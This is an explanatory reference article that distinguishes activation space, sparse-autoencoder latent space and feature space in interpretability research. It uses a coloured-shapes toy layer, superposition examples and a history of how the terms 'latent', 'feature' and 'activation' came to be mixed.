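# Activation space, latent space and feature space in interpretability research

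## The three spaces, defined on one small layer

Interpretability research is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain a trained neural network from the numbers inside it. Activation space is the space of vectors that one layer of the network produces. Latent space, as people who train sparse autoencoders use the term, is the space of codes that a second network learns from those vectors. Feature space has no agreed meaning, but its most useful sense is the space of values of meaningful properties, such as whether a text is in French or whether a picture shows a dog. Researchers can record activations and train a network to turn them into codes, but they usually want to know about the properties.

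A layer with two outputs is enough to define all three spaces. Suppose each picture given to a network shows a red triangle, a red square, a blue triangle or a blue square, and one of the network's middle layers outputs two numbers. The first number is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is +1 for a triangle and −1 for a square. A red triangle gives (1, 1), a red square (1, −1), a blue triangle (−1, 1) and a blue square (−1, −1).

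### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A neuron in an artificial network computes one number by multiplying each of its inputs by a weight, adding the products and a constant (the bias), and usually passing the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer is a group of d neurons that process the same inputs in parallel, and its activation vector is the list of d numbers they output for one input. The coloured-shapes layer has d = 2 and applies no ReLU at its output, so its numbers can be negative.

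Language models are mostly transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces one activation vector per token. The layers communicate through the residual stream, a running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a layer's effect as two additions, leaving out the normalisation steps:

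h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn stands for attention, which mostly moves information between tokens. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a block of neurons that processes each token separately. Both blocks only add to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals its initial vector plus the outputs of all the blocks up to that point.

The coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons in the sense used in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022). The paper explains why with a thought experiment about word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a network's input. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix, and multiply the weights that read the embeddings by the inverse matrix, the network behaves exactly as before, but every coordinate has a different meaning. No coordinate was special to begin with, and the same is true of the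 residual stream. We can't make the same change inside an MLP layer, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. The paper says such a layer has a "privileged basis". It only makes sense to ask what a single coordinate stands for when the architecture gives that coordinate its own role in this way, and the paper uses the word "neuron" only for such coordinates.

### Three meanings of "activation space"

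In its widest sense, activation space is R^d, the set of all lists of d real numbers. For the coloured shapes it is the whole plane, including points like (0.3, −7) that no picture produces. Researchers need the whole space to work with directions, angles and averages. For example, the average of the activations for a red triangle and a blue square is (0, 0), which is a point in the plane but not the activation of any picture.

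The reachable activations are the vectors that some input can produce. The toy layer has four. In a language model, the inputs are prompts, which are finite strings of tokens from a finite vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of up to 1,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts has about 4,700 digits. That number is still finite, so the reachable activations are a finite set of points, which takes up no volume in R^d. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, call everything between the points "holes".

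*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard transformer with smooth components, two different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last token. The proof treats the squared distance between the two vectors as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its own Taylor series, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It is not zero everywhere, because at least one setting of the weights gives the two prompts different vectors. Random initialisation therefore avoids the zero set with probability one, and gradient descent does not move the weights into it. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six language models, with no collisions.

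Mishra and colleagues applied the same methods to steering, the practice of changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. They proved that the steered activation almost surely differs from every activation a prompt can produce. This holds even when the vector is the difference between the mean activations of two sets of prompts, which is the usual choice. Someone could choose a vector that makes the steered activation equal another prompt's activation at one token, but the two would almost surely differ at the next token. The theorem rules out only exact equality, so a steered activation could still be very close to one that a prompt produces. However, when Mishra and colleagues tried to recover prompts from steered activations in three models, the best candidates stayed far from a match.

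All of this depends on inputs being discrete. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) shows that if the input can be any continuous vector, a block that normalises its input and adds its result back to that input can output every vector in R^d, whereas a plain ReLU network generally cannot.

The narrowest sense includes only the activations that occur on real data. If a picture book contains no blue squares, the toy layer produces only three points on that book, although the fourth remains reachable. Similarly, most reachable activations of a language model come from gibberish strings that nobody will type. A lot of earlier work had suggested that, on inputs the model handles stably, activations lie on or near a low-dimensional set inside R^d, and *Why Steering Works* (2026) adopts this as an assumption.

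Real activations differ measurably from random vectors with the same mean and covariance (the centre of the cloud and its spread in each direction). In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) collected activations on web text and other documents, then drew synthetic vectors from a Gaussian distribution with matching mean and covariance. They sent both kinds through the next layer or layers and recorded how much each vector's length changed. Real activations grew moderately, while synthetic ones grew less and at many layers shrank. At the best layer in each model, a simple threshold on this growth separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.965 in a Qwen model, 0.983 in a Llama model and 0.997 in an OLMo model. (AUROC is the chance that a test ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other; guessing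 gives 0.5.) The later layers therefore respond to something that the mean and covariance don't capture. Because the test relies on those layers, it shows how the network treats the two kinds of vector, which might be much harder to tell apart by looking at the vectors alone.

### The sparse autoencoder and its codes

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an intermediate code. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, usually has a code longer than the input, and training pushes most entries of the code to zero. In interpretability the inputs are activation vectors from some layer of the network under study, gathered on real data. Writing h for an activation vector, the SAE first computes the code:

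z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

The matrix W_enc has n rows, one for each latent, where a latent is one unit of the code. Each row forms a weighted sum of the d entries of h. The bias shifts the sum, often downwards so that it works as a threshold, and ReLU sets whatever remains negative to zero. The SAE then rebuilds the activation:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_dec has n columns of d entries each, and the product W_dec z adds up these columns, each multiplied by the value of its latent. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to lower a loss with two parts:

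loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|)

Minimizing the squared error makes the reconstruction more accurate, while the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the values in the code, encourages sparsity. The researcher sets the balance between them through λ. Counting the nonzero latents would measure sparsity more directly, but the count stays constant under small changes in the weights, so gradient descent can't use it. With the L1 penalty, an SAE could halve every value in the code and double every decoder column, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. As Barez and colleagues explain, researchers usually prevent this by holding the decoder columns at length 1. Some newer designs drop the L1 penalty and keep only the k largest entries of each code.

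The code's values z₁, …, zₙ are coordinates of a point in Rⁿ, the latent space. Each decoder column is a vector in R^d, the activation space, and is called the decoder direction of one latent. A researcher can add a decoder direction to the residual stream because the two have the same number of entries. Adding a code to the residual stream makes no sense, because the code's entries are coordinates in a different space.

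The spaces can differ greatly in size. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512-neuron MLP of a one-layer transformer. The SAEs had from 512 to 131,072 latents, and the one studied most closely had 4,096. Even the largest latent space is mostly empty, whatever the data, because the encoder receives only 512 numbers. The codes it can output therefore lie on a folded sheet of at most 512 dimensions inside a 131,072-dimensional space.

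Bricken and colleagues call the encoder's outputs "feature activations" and the decoder's columns "feature directions". *Position* (2025), a paper on what SAEs are good for, defines an SAE's feature as the activation that a single latent computes. So "feature" can refer to a number in one space or a vector in another. Researchers also disagree about whether an autoencoder's units should be called features.

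When n is larger than d, many codes rebuild the same activation. Suppose a dictionary (the full set of decoder directions) contains the directions (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Adding 5 to both of their latents changes the code but not the reconstruction, because the two contributions cancel. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that a code can't be read as recovering the underlying variables until some further principle selects one code among all those that fit. The usual principle is sparsity, which has to be imposed separately because squared error is the same for sparse and dense codes that give the same reconstruction.

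### Features, and a hypothesis that connects them to directions

"Feature" has two basic senses, and many sentences in the literature make sense with either. In the first sense, a feature is a property of the input, such as a picture being red, and doesn't depend on any network. A function ρ(x) can express the property by giving the degree to which each input x has it. In the second sense, a feature is the network's representation of such a property, for example the direction (1, 0) in the coloured-shapes layer. To keep the two apart, Barez and colleagues call the property a concept. They use "feature" for a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the concept and has a causal effect on behaviour connected with it.

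Elhage and colleagues found even the property sense of "feature" hard to define, and considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but this includes mixtures such as "cat plus car", which hardly look like basic units. The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes properties that a network uses but people have not discovered, such as a chemical structure that AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding system, might use. The third, which they had in mind when writing the paper but called slightly circular, defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

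Given some list of m properties, each input has m values, ρ₁(x) to ρₘ(x), and these values are the coordinates of a point in feature space. For the coloured shapes the obvious list has two entries, colour and shape. A claim about how the network stores such values has to connect this space to activation space, and the standard one is the linear representation hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, state it as

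h(x) ≈ Σⱼ ρⱼ(x) wⱼ

where each wⱼ is a fixed vector in activation space. In words: every property has its own direction, an input pushes the activation along that direction in proportion to how strongly it has the property, and the activation is roughly the sum of the pushes. The properties themselves may be very complicated functions of the pixels or the text. Only the step from their values to the activation vector has to be linear. In its strong version the hypothesis covers everything a layer represents, and in its weak version only some of it. The success of linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a named property from activations, counts in favour of the weak version.

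The hypothesis is exactly true of the coloured-shapes layer. With colour and shape each taking the values +1 and −1, the activation equals colour × (1, 0) + shape × (0, 1). The hypothesis is also exactly true for a different list of properties: "is a red triangle", "is a red square", "is a blue triangle" and "is a blue square", each with value 1 or 0 and its own activation vector as its direction. Elhage and colleagues note that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as the features. Since both lists work here, a layer can satisfy the hypothesis exactly and still leave open which properties are its features.

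An SAE's decoder has the same form as the linear representation hypothesis, apart from a bias. The code value zⱼ takes the place of ρⱼ(x), and the decoder direction takes the place of wⱼ. This is why researchers expected SAEs to find features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which trains SAEs on Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet, names the hypothesis as the basis of its approach. The values and directions that an SAE learns may not match the ones in the hypothesis.

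### Superposition: three features in a plane

A layer in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions. Some of the features' directions must overlap, because a space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another.

Shi and colleagues work through a small case with three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, for instance w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The inner product of any two is −1/2. Three features take values of zero or more, and the activation is the sum of the arrows weighted by those values. If only the first feature is present, with value t, the activation is t w₁. The features are read back by taking the activation's inner product with each arrow, which gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. The two negative numbers are interference, false signals for features that are absent. ReLU sets them to zero, leaving the correct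 values t, 0, 0 for every t.

The readout gets worse as more features appear together. If the first two are both present with value t, the inner products are t/2, t/2 and −t, so after ReLU the readout finds the correct two features at half their strength. If all three are present with value t, the arrows cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when nothing is present, so no method can tell the two cases apart. More generally, adding the same amount to all three values never changes the activation. A decoder can get a unique answer only by assuming that at least one of the three features is absent. Sparsity makes this assumption reasonable, because most things are absent from most inputs.

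Even a single dimension can store two features, one pointing up and the other down. Shi and colleagues compare two ways of reading them back when each is present independently with probability p. The best linear readout explains half of each feature's variance whatever p is. A ReLU readout makes a mistake only when both features are present at once, so it improves as the features become sparser. It explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 89 per cent at p = 0.1 and 99 per cent at p = 0.01.

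Trained networks find such arrangements, at least when the networks are small. Elhage and colleagues trained small ReLU networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were dense, the network put the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

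Real layers have far more dimensions than a plane, so they have more room for arrows that barely overlap. Among m arrows of length 1 in d dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))), a classical result called the Welch bound. For three arrows in a plane, the bound is exactly the 1/2 above. For 131,072 arrows in 512 dimensions, the proportions of Bricken and colleagues' largest SAE, it is about 0.044, or an angle of 87.5 degrees. This is only a lower limit, and the directions that a network learns may overlap much more. Still, it shows that a wide layer could in principle hold hundreds of times more features than dimensions with little interference between any two.

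Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, can arise without superposition, although people often take them as a sign of it. If the coloured-shapes layer is rotated by 45 degrees, each of its two coordinates responds to both colour and shape, but the two feature directions are still perpendicular and do not interfere with each other. Barez and colleagues describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis rather than an established fact, partly for this reason and partly because dictionary methods can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition.

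### One set of activations, two codes

An SAE with four latents can code the four activation vectors of the coloured-shapes layer in at least two ways. In one such SAE, the decoder directions run along the axes, with (1, 0) for the red latent, (−1, 0) for blue, (0, 1) for triangle and (0, −1) for square. The encoder rows can be the same four vectors, with all biases zero. A red triangle has h = (1, 1), so the weighted sums are 1, −1, 1 and −1. ReLU turns these into the code (1, 0, 1, 0), and the decoder returns (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1).

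Suppose another SAE's decoder directions run along the diagonals, again with length 1: (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, −0.71). For the same red triangle, the weighted sums are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The code is (1.41, 0, 0, 0), and the decoder returns 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), which is again (1, 1). Here 0.71 and 1.41 are rounded values of 1/√2 and √2. This SAE has one latent for each of the four kinds of picture.

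| Picture | Activation | Code with axis directions | Code with diagonal directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | (1, 1) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1.41, 0, 0, 0) |
| Red square | (1, −1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1.41, 0, 0) |
| Blue triangle | (−1, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1.41, 0) |
| Blue square | (−1, −1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1.41) |

Both SAEs reconstruct every point exactly, so their losses differ only in the penalty. The values in each axis code sum to 2 and those in each diagonal code sum to 1.41, so the diagonal SAE's penalty is 29 per cent lower for any λ. (A trained SAE would have a little error and slightly smaller values, but the diagonal SAE would still have the lower loss.) The diagonal SAE also has fewer active latents per point, one rather than two. No other dictionary could have a lower penalty. A sum of unit vectors with nonnegative weights is never longer than the total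 of the weights, so the values in the code for a point at distance 1.41 from the origin must add up to at least 1.41. A dictionary reaches that minimum when it has a direction pointing straight at each data point, regardless of what the data points mean.

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested a setup close to this example in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. They trained a small network with a two-dimensional hidden layer on inputs that always combined one of two "x" features with one of two "y" features, with all four pairs equally common, and then trained SAEs on the hidden layer. When the two features in a pair always had equal strength, the SAEs learned mostly diagonals, and only one of the five runs at the main setting found any of the original features. When the strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly. When three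 quarters of the inputs contained only one feature, the SAEs were more likely to learn the original features, but some still learned pairs.

It is not clear that this is a failure of the SAEs. Anders and colleagues concede that when every input is a pair, one could call the pairs the natural description of the data. An SAE receives only the activations, and four points at the corners of a square could come from either two colours and two shapes or four kinds of object. The example is also unusual because it has as many pairs as single features. With ten yes-or-no properties in ten dimensions, the axis dictionary needs 20 latents and the dictionary with one direction per combination needs 1,024. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to return to the single features as the number of combinations grows and each becomes rare. But a combination that occurs often enough can still get its own latent,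 and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists such "red triangle" latents among the known limitations of SAEs. The four-point example also doesn't show how often separately trained SAEs disagree in real models, which has to be measured.

Neither code determines which properties the network uses, because that depends on what later layers do with the activations. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(h₁), where h₁ is the first coordinate. It fires for both red pictures regardless of shape, so "red" is a good name for what it uses. If it instead computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), it outputs 1 for a red triangle and 0 for the other three pictures, so it uses the combination of color and shape. The four activations are identical in both cases, so an SAE trained on them would be identical too. Bricken and colleagues say that their decomposition does not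 use a direction's downstream effects, and they consider this an advantage because those effects can then serve as an independent check.

Olah (2023) introduced the example of coloured shapes to this literature in *Distributed Representations*, borrowing it from a 1989 discussion of neural codes by Simon Thorpe. In one of those codes, every combination of colour and shape has its own neuron. A linear probe for "red" would succeed on a layer that uses this code by adding up the neurons for red things, but Olah thinks it wrong to say that the layer has a red feature. Activations allow a probe to build a property out of combinations, much as they allow an SAE to build combinations out of properties.

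The researcher also chooses the number of latents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from the same circle in a two-dimensional space. Each SAE spread its latents around the circle so that each latent covered one section. The larger SAEs had narrower sections and reached a slightly lower loss.

| | Activation space | Latent space | Feature space (as the space of property values) |
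|---|---|---|---|
| What a point is | One activation vector, h | One SAE code, z | One list of property values, ρ₁(x) to ρₘ(x) |
| Number of dimensions | d, one per neuron or channel; 2 for the coloured shapes | n, one per latent; 4 in both SAEs for the coloured shapes | m, one per property; 2 if the properties are colour and shape, 4 if they are the combinations |
| Who fixes that number | The designer of the network | The researcher who trains the SAE | Whoever lists the properties; if the list is meant to be the network's own, its training does, and nobody knows the number in advance |
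| Whether anyone can observe it | Yes, by running the network on an input | Yes, once the SAE exists, though another SAE gives other codes | Partly: people can label inputs for a named property, but they have to infer which properties the network represents |

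## How the three names came to be used for one another

"Latent", "feature" and "activation" come from different fields, and each had a fairly clear meaning in its own field. Interpretability researchers adopted all three to describe vectors inside the same networks. Some of the resulting confusion comes from carelessness, but much of it comes from researchers who use a word correctly by the standards of the field where they learned it.

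### "Latent": from unmeasured causes to compressed pictures

In statistics, a latent variable is a quantity that nobody has measured, which a statistician assumes in order to explain quantities that somebody has. The psychologist Charles Spearman gave the classic example in 1904. Schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, and he explained this by a single unmeasured factor, general intelligence. Factor analysis, the method that grew out of his work, writes the measurements as

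x = Λz + μ + ε

Here x lists one person's test scores and z lists that person's unmeasured factors. The matrix Λ gives the effect of each factor on each score, μ is the average and ε is noise. Without the noise, this has the same form as an SAE's decoder, ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec, which helps explain why the word "latent" and the letter z both carried over. The uniqueness problem carried over too. If the factors follow a standard normal distribution, rotating z and rotating Λ to compensate fits the data exactly as well. In the 1930s the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation in which each test depends on only a few factors, an idea similar to the later sparsity rule.

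Diederik Kingma and Max Welling brought the word "latent" into deep learning with *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), which introduced the variational autoencoder. Their model assumes that each data point x arose from an unobserved z, drawn at random from a simple distribution. The decoder network turns z into x, and the encoder network estimates which values of z could have produced a given x. Because the two networks together look like an ordinary autoencoder, people began to call the middle of any autoencoder its latent space, even if it had no probability model. An ordinary SAE has no such model, and although researchers compute its code from the activation, its training doesn't require the code to be a cause of anything.

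Image generators then made "latent" a common word among programmers. Rombach and colleagues (2022), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first compress pictures with an autoencoder and then train a diffusion model, a network that removes noise step by step, to produce the compressed codes. In Stable Diffusion, the best-known system of this kind, a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 numbers and its code, called "the latent", has 16,384. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, instead use the term for the outputs of the narrowest layer of the denoising network, which this reference calls activations. In a latent diffusion model, "latent space" can therefore refer to either the space of compressed codes or the space of these activations.

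Most people who come to SAEs from image generation expect a latent to be smaller than the input it summarises, but an SAE's code is usually longer than the activation vector it encodes.

### "Feature space": from chosen measurements to whatever a classifier reads

In pattern recognition, a "feature" was a measurement that an engineer had chosen. In the textbook *Pattern Classification* (2001), Duda, Hart and Stork describe a camera system for separating salmon from sea bass at a fish-packing plant. The engineer measures each fish's lightness and width, which makes every fish a point in a plane, and the classifier is a line across that plane. Each axis of this feature space has a meaning because the engineer chose the property it represents.

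Kernel methods, which dominated machine learning in the years before deep networks, dropped that requirement. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, map each input into "a very high-dimension feature space" and look for a flat boundary there. A small example sends a point (a, b) in the plane to three numbers:

φ(a, b) = (a², √2·ab, b²)

The inner product of φ(a, b) and φ(c, d) is (ac + bd)², the square of the inner product of the original points. A computer can therefore compute inner products in the larger space without calculating coordinates there, and no one has to interpret a coordinate such as √2·ab. In this usage, a feature is any number that a linear classifier could use.

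By that standard, the last hidden layer of an image classifier outputs features, because the final layer is a linear classifier that takes them as input. Donahue and colleagues (2013) trained simple classifiers for other tasks on the 4,096 outputs of a late layer in such a network, with good results. They called the method *DeCAF*, short for "deep convolutional activation feature". Using both "activation" and "feature" is correct in the kernel sense, since the layer's activation space is the feature space of the next classifier. In the fish-sorting sense, the name would be correct only if each of the 4,096 numbers measured some recognisable property, an assumption the method didn't need.

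Language researchers inherited the looser usage. A survey, *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), defines a neuron as the output of a single dimension of any component and notes that other authors call the same thing a feature, an expert or a unit. It counts 768 neurons in the output of a layer of BERT, an early transformer from Google. Those 768 numbers are coordinates of the residual stream, so Elhage and colleagues would not call them neurons. A later review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), likewise says that where the architecture gives no coordinate a special role, "calling basis dimensions neurons has no meaning".

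### "Activation space", and Smolensky's two sets of coordinates

The researchers who revived neural networks in the 1980s called their approach connectionism. Their main text was the two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986). In a chapter on linear algebra, Michael Jordan treats the possible activations of a model's input units as a vector space and plots the weights of an output unit as another vector in the same space. The output is the inner product of the two. For inputs of equal length, it is largest when the input points in the same direction as the weights, zero when they are at right angles, and most negative when they point in opposite directions. This is an activation space, though Jordan doesn't use the term, and directions in it already matter more than single coordinates.

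For the input units of early connectionist models, activation space and feature space were the same, because the modellers chose what each unit would represent. *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) describes a model that learned to turn English verbs into their past tenses. It represented "go" as a pattern over a large number of units, each of which had been assigned a phonetic property in advance, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* still introduces input units as having activation values that represent "some feature external to the net". Nobody assigns such properties to hidden units, whose roles come out of training, but people kept the habit of treating a unit and its feature as interchangeable.

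Smolensky saw the difficulty early, in his chapter on the neural and conceptual interpretation of PDP models in the second volume of *Parallel Distributed Processing*. He describes a network's state in two sets of coordinates. One set lists the activity of every unit. The other lists how strongly each of several patterns is present, where a pattern is a vector of activity across the units that stands for a concept.

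A two-unit version of the coloured shapes shows how this works. Let the pattern for colour be (1, 1) and the pattern for shape be (1, −1), with the values of colour (c) and shape (s) coded as before. The unit activities are then

u₁ = c + s and u₂ = c − s

A red triangle gives (2, 0), a red square (0, 2), a blue triangle (0, −2) and a blue square (−2, 0). Neither unit stands for colour or shape, but anyone who knows the patterns can recover colour as c = (u₁ + u₂)/2 and shape as s = (u₁ − u₂)/2. Suppose the next layer computes 2u₁ + u₂ and u₁ + 2u₂, which equal 3c + s and 3c − s. In terms of concepts, using the same two patterns, the layer triples colour and leaves shape unchanged. This description is as exact as the one in terms of units, and it is also linear. In the 1988 article, Smolensky calls the two levels of a purely linear network isomorphic.

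If we add a ReLU to the outputs, the match no longer holds. The red triangle and the red square give (4, 2) and (2, 4), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The blue triangle and the blue square give (−2, −4) and (−4, −2), and ReLU turns both into (0, 0), so the outputs now distinguish shape only for red pictures. The rule is still simple in unit coordinates, since ReLU acts on each unit separately, but in concept coordinates its effect on shape depends on colour. Smolensky argued that the conceptual description still holds approximately for nonlinear networks, because each unit combines its inputs linearly before the nonlinear step and learning generally changes only the weights in that linear part.

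Smolensky also doubted that a concept has one fixed pattern. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had suggested finding the representation of coffee by subtracting "cup without coffee" from "cup with coffee". Smolensky tried this with made-up properties and found that the remainder included "brown liquid contacting porcelain", which would be absent if one started with a can of coffee or a man with coffee. Subtraction therefore gives a family of similar vectors, one for each context. People who now subtract average activations to get a steering vector use much the same method, and their result also depends on which contrasting examples they choose.

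In connectionism, "feature" meant nearly the opposite of what it means now in interpretability research. Smolensky's *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* describes single units as carrying "fine-grained features below the level of the concepts", and concepts as patterns over many units. Its example network for reasoning about electric circuits has "feature units", each of which holds part of the circuit's description. Interpretability researchers since Elhage and colleagues mostly use "feature" for what Smolensky called the concept or its pattern, and treat a unit that lines up with a feature as a fortunate exception. Someone who learned the word from work on superposition would therefore look for features in directions between the axes of activation space, rather than along the axes as someone who learned it from connectionism would.

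Smolensky's picture is still in use. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) explains polysemantic neurons as the result of a change of basis, in which the same point has two descriptions in "different systems of coordinates". This explanation works when there are exactly as many patterns as units, as in the example above. Activation space and feature space are then one space with two sets of axes, and calling it by either name does little harm. The explanation fails under superposition, where feature space has more dimensions than activation space. Many lists of feature values then give the same point, as with the three arrows in a plane, so no change of basis converts one description into the other. I suspect that much of the loose usage in current papers is left over from the case where the two spaces have the same number of dimensions.

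### Two spaces in Kim and colleagues' concept activation vectors

Been Kim and colleagues (2018) separated the spaces explicitly in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. E_m is the vector space of a machine-learning model's state, and E_h is the space in which people think, whose axes correspond to an unknown set of human-understandable concepts. An interpretation is a function from E_m to E_h. Unlike Smolensky's two sets of coordinates, the two spaces can have different numbers of dimensions, and researchers can start without knowing all the axes of E_h.

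The method handles one concept at a time. To study stripes, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network and records the activations at some layer. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector. Next the researcher takes pictures of zebras and calculates for each whether moving its activations slightly along this vector would raise or lower the network's score for "zebra". The result is the fraction of zebra pictures for which the score would rise.

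A linear classifier returns a vector even when the two sets of pictures do not differ systematically. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with many different random sets and accept a concept only if the resulting fractions differ significantly from one half.

The terms were still unsettled. In the title "Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" (Kim et al., 2018), features are input variables such as pixels, and feature attribution means scoring how much each pixel contributed to an answer. Pixels belong to E_m, the paper's vector space for the machine's side. Four years later, in "Toy Models of Superposition" (Elhage et al., 2022), features are the meaningful properties that the network has to store. Kim et al.'s concept activation vector is a direction in activation space named after a human concept, so it is close to what many people now call a feature. Despite its name,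 it is usually not an activation vector, because no image has to produce it.

### One word, several spaces: examples from 2024 to 2026

Language-model researchers have extended "latent" to almost anything that a user doesn't see. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper et al., 2024) trains a model to behave well while an adversary disturbs its hidden activations instead of its input. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao et al., 2024) feeds the model's last hidden state back in as the next input, so that the model can continue reasoning without choosing a word. The phrase "latent reasoning" has since become common for such methods. In both papers, the latent space is the network's activation space, and neither method needs an SAE. "Latent" implicitly contrasts with the input text in the first paper and with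 reasoning written out in words in the second.

Calling a model's hidden states "latent" is a natural extension of the statistical term, but it reverses part of the original meaning. Statisticians call intelligence latent because they cannot measure it directly. Users do not see the hidden states, but anyone who runs the model can record them exactly.

Barez and colleagues cover two further uses of "latent" in their 2026 survey. In Multi-Head Latent Attention, a component of the DeepSeek models, it refers to a compressed vector from which the attention layer rebuilds the information it uses about earlier tokens. In LatentQA, a method that trains a language model to answer questions about activations, the latents are the activations themselves. The survey also has a section on SAEs, so all of these meanings appear in one document.

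"Feature space" is also used inconsistently. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* (2024), Lan and colleagues compare the decoder directions of SAEs trained on different models, so their feature spaces consist of vectors that SAEs have learned. Their abstract uses "latent spaces" for the models' own intermediate layers. This reference uses the two terms the other way around.

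Google's online explainer *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) shifts between the terms within a few paragraphs. It introduces features as "concepts that the model might use as part of its internal reasoning". It calls the whole SAE code "the latent" and its entries "latent neurons", and a section on labelling neurons gives labels to these entries. Near the end it asks what features the model uses to reason, and answers with a map of "the 16384 features of Gemma Scope", a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma models. Here, the features are the entries of a code, and there are 16,384 of them because somebody chose that width. This is forgivable in a tutorial, which is easier to follow with fewer terms, but a beginner could easily conclude that researchers had counted the model's concepts.

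In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, the physicists Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) use "latent" and "feature" in several senses. They give "correlations of activations" as an example of latent features, but a correlation is a statistic over many inputs, so it isn't a point in any of the three spaces. They also write of a "latent hierarchy of features" that emerges in training, where "latent" has its everyday meaning. Elsewhere they describe how a "scientist" feature splits, in a larger SAE, into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. These features are SAE latents. Each passage is understandable by itself, but someone who searches the literature for "latent features" will have difficulty combining the results.

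Defining "feature" carefully doesn't always prevent inconsistent use. In their survey's discussion of SAEs, Barez and colleagues list "dead features" among the failure modes, meaning latents that stay at zero on practically every input. A dead latent predicts nothing and has no effect on behaviour, so it isn't a feature by the survey's own definition. The phrase is standard, so writers on SAEs have to use it or replace it. For this sort of reason, some researchers have proposed reserving "latent" for an SAE's units.

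### Why the mixing continues

Even authors who distinguish all three spaces have to use phrases that blur them. "Activation" alone usually means a layer's whole output vector, while "feature activation" usually means the value of one latent. In the coloured-shapes example with axis directions, the activation for a red triangle is (1, 1), the activation of the red latent is 1, and the list of "feature activations" is (1, 0, 1, 0). That list is a point in latent space, though neither "feature" nor "activation" suggests this. The definition in Barez and colleagues also uses both senses of "activation", since in it a feature lies in activation space and has an activation of its own.

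The same symbols also have different meanings in different papers, sometimes from the same research group, so a reader who skips the definitions can misread the equations. Elhage and colleagues used x for the list of feature values that their toy network has to store. A year later, Bricken and colleagues, including several of the same people, used x for the activation vector that an SAE has to decompose.

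| Symbol | Some of its meanings |
|---|---|
| x | The prompt (Barez and colleagues); the feature values (Elhage and colleagues); the activation vector (Bricken and colleagues) |
| h | The residual stream (Barez and colleagues); the rest of the network, from the chosen layer to the output score (Kim and colleagues) |
| z | An unobserved cause of the data (Kingma and Welling); the activations of a network's middle units (Jordan's 1986 chapter); an SAE's code (this reference) |
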